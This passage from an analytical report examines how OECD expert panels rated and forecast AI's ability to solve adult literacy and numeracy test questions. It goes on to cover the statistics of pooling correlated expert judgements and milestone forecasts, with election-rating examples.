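In literacy, the choice of rule makes little difference. In numeracy, the yes/no and weighted rules cover different sets of questions, so the one-point gap between their results (66% and 67%) doesn't show that the choice of rule matters little there too.

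### The questions without a majority

The OECD reports how many questions reached a majority under each rule. Multiplying that number by the published share gives the approximate number of solvable questions. Counting every undecided question as a no, and then as a yes, gives the lowest and highest possible share for the whole test.

| Test and rule | Questions with a majority | Of these, solvable | Published share | Possible share of all questions |
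|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, yes/no | 54 of 57 | 43 | 80% | 75–81% |
| Literacy, weighted | 53 of 57 | 43 | 81% | 75–82% |
| Literacy, half-yes | 54 of 57 | 45 | 83% | 79–84% |
| Numeracy, yes/no | 53 of 56 | 35 | 66% | 62.5–68% |
| Numeracy, weighted | 42 of 56 | 28 | 67% | 50–75% |
| Numeracy, half-yes | 48 of 56 | 35 | 73% | 62.5–77% |

The weighted rule for numeracy leaves 14 of the 56 questions undecided. About 28 of the other 42 are solvable, which gives the 67%. AI's share of the whole test ranges from 28 / 56 = 50%, if it can answer none of the 14, to 42 / 56 = 75%, if it can answer all of them. At 50% AI is slightly worse than an adult at Level 2, who answers 52% of the numeracy questions, and at 75% it is slightly better than an adult at Level 3. Counting each undecided question as half gives 35 / 56 = 62.5%.

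The 14 undecided questions are also somewhat harder than the rest. Five are at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and two at Level 4 or above. Leaving them out tilts the sample towards questions that adults find easy, though experts did not expect the same questions to be easy for AI. Under the yes/no rule, AI's numeracy score is 67% at Level 1 and below, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% at Level 4 and above.

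Switching from the weighted rule to the half-yes rule raises the number of numeracy questions rated solvable from about 28 to 35 and lowers the number rated unsolvable from about 14 to 13. Nearly all the newly decided questions were rated solvable, as expected when a Maybe can only add to the yes vote.

The OECD also tried a stricter rule, requiring two-thirds of the votes to agree. The table shows how many questions still had a result under this rule.

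| Rule | Literacy, simple majority | Literacy, two-thirds | Numeracy, simple majority | Numeracy, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 54 | 48 | 53 | 18 |
| Weighted | 53 | 30 | 42 | 3 |
| Half-yes | 54 | 42 | 48 | 8 |

Three questions out of 56 are too few to support any statement about numeracy, and the OECD does not make one from them. Even the yes/no rule, which settles 18 questions, leaves 38 undecided, so the share for the whole test could lie anywhere in a range 68 percentage points wide.

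Requiring a stricter majority can raise AI's score. At Level 4 and above, AI's literacy score is 70% (seven of ten questions) under a simple majority and 86% (six of seven) under a two-thirds majority. The stricter rule removed three questions, two of which had counted against AI. The OECD calls the 86% the conservative measure and warns that it depends on very few questions.

### Undecided experts and divided experts

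The experts were more certain about numeracy than about literacy but agreed less, and many numeracy votes were nearly even. Maybe and Don't know made up 12% of all answers in numeracy and 20% in literacy. Among experts who took a side, the average majority was 62% on a numeracy question and 78% on a literacy question.

Even random answers would produce a majority above 50%, because one side usually gets a few more votes by luck. With about 13 valid votes on a typical numeracy question, coin flips would give an average majority of

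1/2 + C(12, 6) / 2¹³ = 0.50 + 924 / 8192 ≈ 61%

where C(12, 6) is the number of ways to choose six out of 12. The panel's 62% is barely higher. With about nine valid votes on a typical literacy question, coin flips would give about 64%, well below the 78% that the experts reached.

The numeracy experts weren't guessing, though. Most of the disagreement came from two camps whose members voted the same way on almost everything. The OECD counts five experts with average ratings between 0% and 20% and four with averages between 80% and 100%. (Its chapter on implications counts five in each camp, and its methodology chapter counts four in each among the first 11 experts.)

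Suppose that all 15 experts vote yes or no on every question, that the five pessimists always vote no and that the four optimists always vote yes. A majority requires eight votes, so a question is rated solvable only if at least four of the other six experts vote yes. If each of those six independently votes yes 60% of the time, about 54% of the questions are rated solvable. If one of the six becomes an optimist, only three of the remaining five need to vote yes, and the share rises to about 68%. In this example, changing one expert's outlook raises the result by 14 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between several of the published results.

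A single vote often decided whether a numeracy question counted as solvable, and the OECD says this may have made the results arbitrary. To check for the effect of uncertainty, it recalculated the numeracy score without the ten questions that had three or more Maybe or Don't know answers, and the results were similar. This check could not reveal the problem of close votes because it removed only questions on which experts were unsure. A question with seven confident yes votes and eight confident no votes would have stayed in the score.

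Based on these scores, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The numeracy figure is a range apparently because AI scored about as well as Level 2 adults on the easier questions and Level 3 adults on the harder ones. The range does not seem to include the uncertainty from split votes.

### Narrow systems and general systems

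Much of the disagreement was about what kind of system to imagine. Experts who pictured a narrow system built for one question or question type gave high ratings, while those who pictured a general system that could handle the whole test and similar problems outside it gave low ratings. The instruction to imagine one system per test did not prevent these differences.

One numeracy question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks for the reimbursement for her last trip. To answer it, the test-taker multiplies the miles by the rate per mile and adds a fixed daily amount. One group of experts argued that developers could train an existing question-answering system on enough similar tables. Another group accepted that this might work for the logbook but doubted that anyone could combine it with solutions to all the other questions in a single system, so they rated the question low.

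The panel split in a similar way over a literacy question that shows two bar charts and asks which two countries have values within a certain range on one of them. Nearly everyone agreed that reading charts was still hard for AI. The optimists thought enough training data with similar charts would solve the problem within the budget, while the pessimists thought a general system for such tasks would require a technological breakthrough.

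The experts also imagined different designs for a numeracy system. One optimist proposed a program that recognised the type of question and passed it to a specialised system. An expert in the middle of the range suggested separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some of the pessimists wanted a single system that learned from text and images together, a technique then at an early stage. Each group's ratings were quite reasonable given the design it had in mind.

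The experts disagreed about AI itself much less than their ratings suggest. The OECD found that, in the discussion, both camps seemed to agree that a collection of narrow systems could solve the numeracy test and that general mathematical ability was out of reach. A forecaster who had only the ratings would have thought the panel was evenly divided on the state of AI.

Averaging the ratings would not have resolved this disagreement. The OECD points out that averages are close to 50% on questions where the opposing camps cancel out, which readers could mistake for a finding that AI is moderately good at those questions. An average of 50% would be a fairly reasonable probability if nobody knew which interpretation of the task was right. But here the organisers could choose the interpretation themselves, which would remove more of the disagreement than any rule for combining the votes.

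The OECD gave the four specialists a fuller description of the test with nine example questions, asked each to describe one system that could do the whole test, and replaced the USD 1 million limit with the budget of a major commercial project. The four found the task clear, but their ratings still ranged from very negative to mostly positive, with two in the middle.

This time the cause was the year allowed for preparation. Research on mathematical reasoning had moved quickly since the first round, with a new benchmark called MATH and language models such as Google's Minerva. Three of the specialists based their ratings of "current" AI on a one-year forecast, arguing that AI was so close to solving the test that a project would succeed within the year. The fourth rated the techniques as they stood and gave low ratings, but agreed that AI would probably solve the test within a year.

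Milestones can have both of these problems. "AI passes the test" could mean one general system or several specialised ones, and "by the end of 2028" could mean that the system exists by then or only that someone could build it. The same expert may well say "likely" under one reading and "unlikely" under another.

### The fall in numeracy between 2016 and 2021

Under the yes/no rule, the two panels' scores for AI rose from 55% to 80% in literacy over five years but fell from about 80% to 66% in numeracy. AI had not lost any ability in that time, and the OECD itself calls the numeracy result implausible.

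The fall was largest on the hardest questions, at 19 points for Level 3 and 35 for Level 4 and above. Only six numeracy questions are at Level 4 or above, so each is worth about 17 points. Averaging the ratings instead of using majorities also shows a fall, but a smaller one at these levels, because an average changes little when a vote goes from 6–5 to 5–6.

Six people served on both panels, so changes in membership don't affect a comparison of their ratings. The OECD gives each person's average numeracy rating, excluding "Maybe" answers.

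| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Mean of the six | 58% | 67% |

Four of the six experts raised their ratings, one hardly changed, and one, Rus, went from 70% to almost zero. He explained that his rating fell because he had imagined a much more general system the second time, not because he thought AI had deteriorated. The mean of the other five rose from 56% to 80%.

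When scored by majority, the ratings from the same six experts also show a rise instead of a fall. Between 2016 and 2021, the score rose from around 70% to 86% on questions up to Level 2, from 54% to 93% at Level 3, and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. Weighting each level by its number of questions, the overall score rose from roughly 59% to 86%, or about 27 points. The six experts' mean rating rose by only 8 points.

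The pooling rule explains much of that difference. Rus's change of interpretation lowers the mean by about 11 points, since (70 − 2) / 6 ≈ 11, but under majority rule the other five experts can outvote him. Majority rule handled this problem well but did worse on the full panel, where enough people imagined a general system to change the result on many questions.

Six experts are too few to establish how much AI's numeracy improved. The change in their mean rating is not statistically significant (p = 0.65), and chance alone would often produce a change that large. The OECD concludes that changes in AI's numeracy are hard to determine because the measured change depends on which experts it includes.

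The evidence for a rise in literacy is stronger. Among the six repeat experts, the score rose from 48% to 85%, a larger increase than the full panels', and the rise fits the arrival of large pre-trained language models in 2018. The statistical support is still modest, though. The OECD calls the difference between the full panels' average ratings significant, but its p-value of 0.08 misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

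Using the same experts each time removes one source of error when measuring progress with repeated ratings, but Rus's ratings show that the same person can interpret a question differently five years later. Asking repeat experts to explain any large change, as the OECD did, takes little effort.

### What the panels forecast for 2026

Both studies also asked for forecasts for 2026. In 2016, only three of the 11 experts (Davis, Forbus and Graesser) gave these ten-year forecasts. In 2021, all 11 experts gave five-year forecasts for every question. The OECD shortened the period partly because researchers are used to forecasting their own work three to five years ahead in grant applications.

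The table gives the scores under the yes/no rule for the harder questions. The 2016 panel's numeracy scores are approximate because they are calculated from the 2021 scores and the published falls.

| Questions | 2016 panel, AI in 2016 | Three experts in 2016, AI in 2026 | 2021 panel, AI in 2021 | 2021 panel, AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 91% | 68% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 20% | 80% | 70% | 100% |
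| Numeracy, Level 3 | 82% | 86% | 63% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The two numbers in the last row, 75% for 2016 and 40% for ten years later, come from different sets of experts, so they don't show that the panel expected AI to get worse at hard numeracy questions. The three forecasters were the most sceptical members of the panel on numeracy, and they would have rated AI in 2016 far below 75%. A forecast is only comparable with a rating of the present if the same experts gave both.

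The 2021 panel's 100% means that, for each of the 113 questions, most of the experts who took a side expected AI to be able to answer it. Those experts need not have been certain. If every expert had rated every question at 75%, the yes/no rule would still give 100%, although the expected number of questions AI could answer would be 113 × 0.75 ≈ 85.

The four specialists each gave one rating for the whole numeracy test in five years' time, instead of 56 separate ones, and their answers also come out at 100%. Predicting that AI will get every question right is a stronger claim than predicting success on each question separately. If the 56 questions were independent and AI had a 0.99 chance on each, its chance of getting them all right would be 0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 57%. The questions are certainly not independent, so the true gap between 99% and the chance of a perfect score would be smaller, but a panel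 should not treat the two kinds of forecast as interchangeable.

The difference between the 2016 and 2021 forecasts also has several possible causes. AI had improved, the forecast period was half as long, and eight members of the 2021 panel had given no forecast in 2016. The published scores don't show how much each factor contributed. Comparing the three original forecasters' ratings from both years would be more informative, and the OECD lists online tables of individual ratings for 2026 that could supply one of the two sets needed.

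### What a test of newer models could settle

The OECD has also tested language models directly on a related exam, its PISA test for 15-year-olds. *Putting AI to the test* (OECD, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students solved 51% on average. Both models beat the average student in reading and science.

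The literacy panel's judgement fits these results, since it also placed AI above the average person. The numeracy panel put AI at 66%, above the average adult's 57%, but GPT-4 scored below the average student in mathematics several months after the last expert had answered. This is weak evidence that the optimists were too generous, because the exams are different and the OECD tested the models as they were, whereas the panel imagined a team with a year and a budget to adapt them.

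The PISA results are also too old to settle the forecasts for 2026. By 2025 the OECD's *From PISA to AI* assumed that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests like PISA. That compares ChatGPT with students, whereas the 2021 panel forecast that AI would be able to answer every question in a different test.

To check that forecast properly, someone would have to run a recent model on all 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions, including their graphs and images, and mark its answers the way adults' answers are marked. A perfect score from one unmodified model would confirm the forecast under both the narrow and the general reading, unless the model had already seen the questions in training.

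A few wrong answers would be harder to interpret. If the allowance for adaptation also applies to the forecasts, an unmodified model's failure doesn't show that a team with a year and USD 1 million would fail. The response format could also cause errors. Some questions require clicking on an answer or highlighting a passage, and experts in 2021 expected such formats to give computers considerable trouble. An organiser would have to decide whether a model that names the right country but can't click on it has solved the question.

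In the 2016 ratings, the numeracy question with the lowest score asked how many bottles were in a picture of a package. Most adults find it easy, and so would a computer that could see all the bottles, but the packaging hid many of them. The OECD attributed the experts' low rating to the difficulty of object recognition, not number skills. A correct answer from a recent model would therefore show progress in vision but reveal little about numeracy.

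The ratings of AI in 2021 are even harder to verify, since nobody built the hypothetical systems the experts imagined. A researcher could adapt a model from that period to the test today, and a high score would support the optimists under the narrow reading. Testing the pessimists' claim, that no general system could handle both the test and similar tasks outside it, would also require new questions.

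### The capability indicators of 2025

In June 2025 the OECD published the beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, a broader way of describing what AI can do. The nine indicators rate AI on abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity, vision and social interaction, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving web pages, and Level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

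A level on these scales describes how demanding the tasks are that AI can perform, while a rating such as "likely" or "leaning yes" describes how confident an expert is. OECD staff put large language models at Level 3 on the language scale. On the problem-solving scale, these models were at Level 1, below older rule-based systems at Level 2. Across all nine scales, the best AI of the time was at Level 2 or 3. These levels cover systems released up to the end of 2024 and leave out reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1, so they are a poor guide to AI in 2026.

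The indicators rely on expert judgement at several points. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped to write the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Experts also judge whether existing tests of AI are relevant and what the results mean, and they estimate the level themselves where no good tests exist. They do this most often for social interaction and creativity, and for the upper levels of the scales in general.

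AI's place on a scale is the highest level at which its performance is robust and reliable, so the method avoids voting on individual test questions, which caused so much trouble in 2021. Experts can still disagree about whether the same benchmark result shows reliable performance, and a single published level doesn't show how close that decision was.

The indicators could be useful for writing milestones, such as "AI reaches Level 4 on the language scale by the end of 2028". That is more specific than "AI understands language as well as people do", because the OECD publishes a description of each level. However, experts would have to decide whether AI has reached the level, as well as forecast whether it will. The forecasting panel's probability should therefore account for the chance that the assessment will be ambiguous or disputed.

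The levels, like the ratings, are ordinal. The OECD says they differ qualitatively and are not simply equal steps. OECD (2026), a paper that links the indicators to occupations, nonetheless builds a numerical index of the gap between what AI can do and what a job requires. If that index subtracts one level from another, it treats the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as equal to the step from Level 4 to Level 5. That may be acceptable for a rough ranking of jobs, but converting the gap into years would require evidence about how long each step takes.

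For 2026, the project's priorities were to OECD keep the indicators current and connect them to job tasks.

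## Correlated errors among experts and among milestones

Nine of the OECD's 15 numeracy experts belonged to one of two opposed camps, so the panel held far fewer than 15 separate opinions. Most panels probably have a milder version of this problem. AI experts read many of the same papers and share many assumptions, so they tend to err in the same direction about a milestone. Agreement among ten of them may therefore provide little more information than one expert's opinion.

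Milestones can be correlated too. If AI progress as a whole is slower than expected, several milestones on a list will probably miss their deadlines together, even if every expert worked from different evidence. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of milestones met on time, but it makes totals far above or below that number more likely. Correlation among experts instead limits how much a panel's agreement should raise the probability of one milestone.

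### How many experts a panel is worth

Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The error of the experts' average then has a variance of

(1/n²) × (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The nσ² comes from each expert's own error, and the rest comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of experts. An average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

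effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eleven experts with r = 0.5 count as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

| Experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of experts can't exceed 1/r, so with r = 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analysed this kind of model with normally distributed errors and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) tried to make the result more intuitive, since many people are surprised by how little another correlated expert usually adds. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) showed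 that dependent experts who give probabilities are also worth no more than the same number of independent ones, although in some cases the analysis gives only bounds on the equivalent number.

*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimates r from a US survey of professional forecasters that began in 1968 and has had about 40 participants since 1990. The estimates are 0.80–0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58–0.65 for forecasts of inflation, depending on how far ahead the forecasters looked. The table shows the average squared error for forecasts one quarter ahead, relative to that of a single forecaster.

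| Forecasters averaged | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 15 | 81.5% | 60.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five forecasters. Adding an eleventh brings only 1.8% as much improvement as adding a second, whatever the value of r.

Equal correlation between every pair of experts is unrealistic, but Diebold and colleagues prove that even when correlations differ between pairs, the formula is exact for the average over all possible groups of a given size, if r is the average covariance divided by the average variance. A particular group of five can still do much better or worse than average.

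These values of r are probably too high for AI panels, or at least they measure something slightly different. A sudden recession makes every growth forecast wrong in the same direction, even those by people who have never read each other's work. Part of the 0.80 therefore reflects unforeseeable events.

### When everyone makes the same assumption

Suppose each of 11 experts is right about milestones 70% of the time. They judge half of the milestones independently. For the other half, all 11 rely on the same assumption, such as that some company will choose to build the system, and that assumption leads to the right answer 70% of the time. The correlation between any two experts' correctness is then 0.5.

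If the experts always judged independently, their majority would be right 92% of the time. With the shared assumption it is right

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.81

of the time, and no number of extra experts can raise this above 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears. All 11 experts vote yes with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.36 if the milestone arrives, and with probability 0.15 if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, a unanimous yes vote therefore implies a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.15) ≈ 0.71 that the milestone arrives. A vote of 9 to 2 in favor, which can happen only when the experts judge independently, implies a probability of more than 0.99.

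Real panels are never this all-or-nothing, so a 9–2 vote doesn't generally deserve more trust than an 11–0 vote. But the example does show why it is worth asking the members of a unanimous panel for their reasons. If all 11 experts give the same reason, they should count as little more than one expert.

### What four "leaning yes" ratings imply

Suppose four experts each rate a milestone "leaning yes", a category assigned a value of 0.65. The combined probability depends on how much their evidence overlaps, and a simple model shows the size of this effect.

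Each expert observes one piece of evidence, a number x. It is normally distributed with mean +μ if the milestone will arrive and −μ if it won't, and with standard deviation s in both cases. Given the outcome, any two experts' numbers have correlation r. All the experts start with a probability of 0.50 and interpret their own evidence correctly, so an expert's log-odds are 2μx / s².

Someone who saw all n numbers would use their average, x̄, which has a variance of s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. That person's log-odds would be

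2μx̄ / (s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n) = effective number of experts × average log-odds

A probability of 0.65 has log-odds of 0.62. Multiplying by the effective number and converting back gives the last column of the table.

| Correlation r | Effective number | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent evidence) | 4 | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
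| 1 (the same evidence) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The four ratings are identical in every row, so they can't show which row applies. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also uses a normal model and finds that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

### Extremizing and when it backfires

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. A common method is to multiply its log-odds by a factor a > 1. In the model above, the right factor is the effective number of experts. For M1 in the small example, the average log-odds are 1.46, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. With r = 0.5 the factor is 1.6, and extremizing raises the probability to 0.91. Milestones at 0.50, such as M4 and M5, stay there whatever the factor.

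The argument for extremizing is that each expert stays closer to 50% than someone with everyone's evidence would. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls a pooling method efficient if it uses all the information in the forecasts without distorting it. An average is not efficient when the experts hold different evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, took a similar concern into account. It fitted a curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves by taking the median of each parameter, partly because this is less prone than averaging probabilities to pulling forecasts towards the centre.

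Extremizing makes the forecast less accurate if the experts mostly share the same evidence. The next table shows how much each forecast for the four "leaning yes" ratings adds to the expected Brier score.

| Forecast | If the evidence is the same (correct answer 0.65) | If it is independent (correct answer 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65, no extremizing | 0 | 0.074 |
| 0.73 | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| 0.92 | 0.074 | 0 |

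Full extremizing loses as much when the experts share the same evidence as it gains when their evidence is independent. A moderate factor is a reasonable hedge, since 0.73 adds very little error in the first case and halves the loss in the second.

It can also backfire when the experts didn't start at 50%, since the pooled forecast should move away from their starting point. If L₀ is the log-odds of the starting point and L̄ the experts' average log-odds, the model gives

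pooled log-odds = L₀ + a × (L̄ − L₀)

With a = 1.6, if four experts started at 0.20 and now say 0.65, the combined forecast is 0.86, because their evidence was strongly positive. If they started at 0.80 and now say 0.65, the combined forecast is 0.54, because their evidence was negative. Ordinary extremizing would give 0.73 in both cases. For a milestone that most people in the field expected to be met, as in the second case, it would raise the forecast above 0.65 when the forecast should fall.

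Overconfidence among experts also causes errors. Suppose four experts say "likely", or 0.85, when their evidence justifies log-odds only half as large, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. With r = 0.5, the correct pooled probability is 0.80. The plain average of 0.85 is too high, and extremizing raises it to 0.94.

A forecaster with a new panel on AI can't rule out any of these problems, so the plain average is the safer default. A forecaster who wants to extremize should estimate the factor from earlier milestones with known outcomes, not from the experts' agreement.

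### Measuring and reducing the overlap

Diebold and colleagues also give a simple way to estimate r from past errors. The forecaster averages the product of the errors over all pairs of experts and divides by the average squared error. This works well for predicting how much averaging will improve a score, but with yes-or-no milestones it can't provide the r needed for extremizing.

Consider experts who say either 0.65 or 0.35 and are right 65% of the time, with completely independent evidence. If the milestone arrives, an expert's error is 0.35 with probability 0.65 and 0.65 with probability 0.35, so the average error is 0.455 and the average squared error is 0.2275. The same figures apply, with the signs reversed, if it doesn't arrive. The estimate of r is then

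0.455² / 0.2275 = 0.91

although the evidence has no correlation at all. The experts' errors are similar because they all forecast the same event, and an outcome of 1 or 0 is far from any cautious probability. Someone who used 0.91 would count four independent experts as 1.1.

To measure how much the experts' evidence overlaps, a forecaster has to separate the milestones that arrived from those that didn't and check whether the experts' log-odds are correlated within each group. This requires a fair number of resolved milestones. Until enough have resolved, asking each expert to list the main evidence behind a rating is easier and probably more informative.

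Organisers can also reduce the overlap when they choose the panel. *Combining Forecasts* describes forecasts as almost always positively correlated and recommends using different data or methods. For AI milestones, a panel could include someone who extrapolates benchmark scores, someone who builds the systems and someone who knows the task AI is supposed to do. Jacobs suggests training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent, or using pooling methods that allow for dependence.

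A less accurate expert can be worth including for this reason. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* concludes that the most accurate type of forecaster should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members share the least error should dominate a large one. Suppose type A has an error variance of 1.0 and an error correlation of 0.8 between members, and type B has a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2.

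| Group size | Variance of the average, all type A | Variance of the average, all type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

One A is better than one B, but ten Bs are much better than ten As.

### The spread of a count

The number of milestones that arrive would be uncertain even with better experts. The total can be far from its expected value when every pooled probability is correct, and correlation among the milestones makes this more likely.

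A milestone with probability p adds p to the expected count and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The table shows these values for the small example.

| Milestone | Probability p | Variance p(1 − p) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.400 |
| M2 | 0.6625 | 0.224 | 0.473 |
| M3 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.490 |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| M5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| M6 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.433 |
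| Sum | 3.31 | 1.311 | 2.796 |

If the milestones are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the variances, and its standard deviation is √1.311 ≈ 1.15. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, each ordered pair adds ρ times the product of its two standard deviations. Those products add up to the square of the summed standard deviations minus the summed variances:

2.796² − 1.311 ≈ 6.505

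With ρ = 0.2 the variance of the total is 1.311 + 0.2 × 6.505 ≈ 2.612, and the standard deviation is √2.612 ≈ 1.62. The expected count is still 3.31, because it is the sum of the probabilities and doesn't depend on correlation.

Longer lists offer less protection than people might expect. For m milestones at 0.50, the standard deviation of the total is

√(0.25 × m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

For 100 milestones that each have a 50% chance of being reached, the standard deviation of the number reached is 5 if the outcomes are independent and 22.8 if each pair has a correlation of ρ = 0.2. A forecaster who assumed independence would think a total of 30 almost impossible, but with ρ = 0.2 it would be unremarkable.

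A shared factor produces this kind of correlation. Let z be a random number from a standard normal curve that represents general AI progress, with positive values for faster progress than expected. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before, and w is the weight of the shared factor, a milestone with overall probability p has, for a given z, the probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √w × z) / √(1 − w))

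Averaging this over all values of z gives exactly p. A weight of w = 0.31 gives a correlation of about 0.2 between two milestones that each have a probability of 0.50. The next table uses this weight to show the same six milestones when progress is one standard deviation slower than expected, as expected, and one standard deviation faster.

| Milestone | Slow (z = −1) | As expected (z = 0) | Fast (z = 1) |
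|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| M2 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| M3 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| M4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| M5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| M6 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Expected count | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The probabilities of the toss-ups M4 and M5 change the most, from 0.25 to 0.75. Both can fail in a slow period even if the panel is right that each has an even chance overall.

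### One-sided toss-ups in elections

Cook's final House ratings in 2020 had 229 seats at least leaning Democratic, 179 at least leaning Republican and 27 toss-ups. Republicans won all 27 toss-ups. If each had been an independent coin flip, the chance of that would have been 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million.

Counting each toss-up as half a seat for each party gave the Democrats 242.5 seats, but they won 222. The toss-ups account for 13.5 seats of the 20.5-seat error. The other seven were seats that Cook rated as leaning or likely Democratic but Republicans won. No Republican favourite lost, so all the upsets favoured the Republicans.

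The result is much less surprising if a national shift affects all the races. Suppose a party has the same chance of winning each toss-up, but nobody knows before the election what that chance is. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then every total from 0 to 27 wins is equally likely, and the outcomes of any two races have a correlation of 1/3. If values near 0.5 are more plausible, as in a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, the correlation is 0.2.

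| Correlation between two toss-ups | Chance that Republicans win all 27 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 134 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 145 |
| 0.33 | 1 in 28 |

Each race taken alone still has a 50% chance in all three rows. Splitting toss-ups evenly was therefore a reasonable rule, and it fits Cook's long-run record, but it gave a very poor forecast for 2020.

Errors in races with a favourite also cluster in particular years. Jasny found that half of Cook's missed presidential calls since 1984 came in 2016, when Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all rated Lean Democratic. Democratic favourites have also lost somewhat more often than Republican ones over the whole period. Jasny suggests this may be because the Republican waves of 1994 and 2010 were bigger than the Democratic waves of 2006 and 2018. The difference in hit rates could therefore depend on four elections, even though it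 is calculated from thousands of races.

Suppose a panel rates ten AI milestones as toss-ups and a forecaster publishes "five of ten" without a range. If the milestones are independent, the chance that the forecast is off by at least three (two or fewer arrive, or eight or more) is 11%. With a correlation of 0.2 from the hump-shaped curve, that chance is 41%.

### What a shared factor would change in PollyVote

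PollyVote simulates an election 100,000 times, drawing each race's outcome at random using only that race's pooled probability. The simulations produce a distribution of seats or electoral votes and each party's chance of winning a majority.

The large number of runs reduces random noise but not the error from assuming independence. With 100,000 runs, random noise in an estimated probability is at most about 0.3 percentage points, while the error from ignoring correlation can be far larger.

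The Crystal Ball's 2024 House ratings, before it assigned the toss-ups, show how much correlation can matter. Democrats had 209 seats at least leaning their way, so they needed nine of the 14 toss-ups for a majority. If every other seat is certain, their chance of winning at least nine is 21% when the toss-ups are independent and 36% when the correlation between them is 0.2.

PollyVote could include a shared factor by drawing one value of z at the start of each run, adjusting every race's probability with the formula above and then drawing the outcomes. Akashic similarly starts each of its 10,000 runs with a random national wave that moves every race in the same direction. The typical size of the wave differs between the Senate, the House and governorships, but Akashic doesn't publish those sizes, so outsiders can't check whether they fit past elections.

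PollyVote would also need to raise its 90% probability for Safe seats before using the formula. In a run with z = 1 in the Democrats' favour and w = 0.31, the formula gives them about 19% of Safe Republican seats, or 34 out of 180, which is absurd. When seats are simulated independently, the low probability for Safe seats spreads out the simulated totals somewhat, which partly hides the missing correlation.

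### What a shared factor would change in the test by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues used a similar simulation to check whether AI researchers' milestone forecasts fitted what had happened by 1 January 2022. They drew each milestone's outcome separately, using the pooled probability that it would be achieved by that date. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and counted the successes in each run.

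| Survey | Average simulated total | 95% range | Actually achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1–7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0–4 | 1 |

The two successes from the 2016 list were beating top poker players and outperforming the human benchmark on Atari games. Both observed totals are inside the simulated ranges, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that neither total differed significantly from the forecast.

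The published description of the simulation mentions no shared factor. Adding one would leave the averages at 3.92 and 1.65 but widen the ranges. Two achieved milestones would then be even less surprising, so the conclusion would still hold. It would be less informative, however, because a wider range of acceptable totals makes the test less able to detect overly optimistic forecasts.

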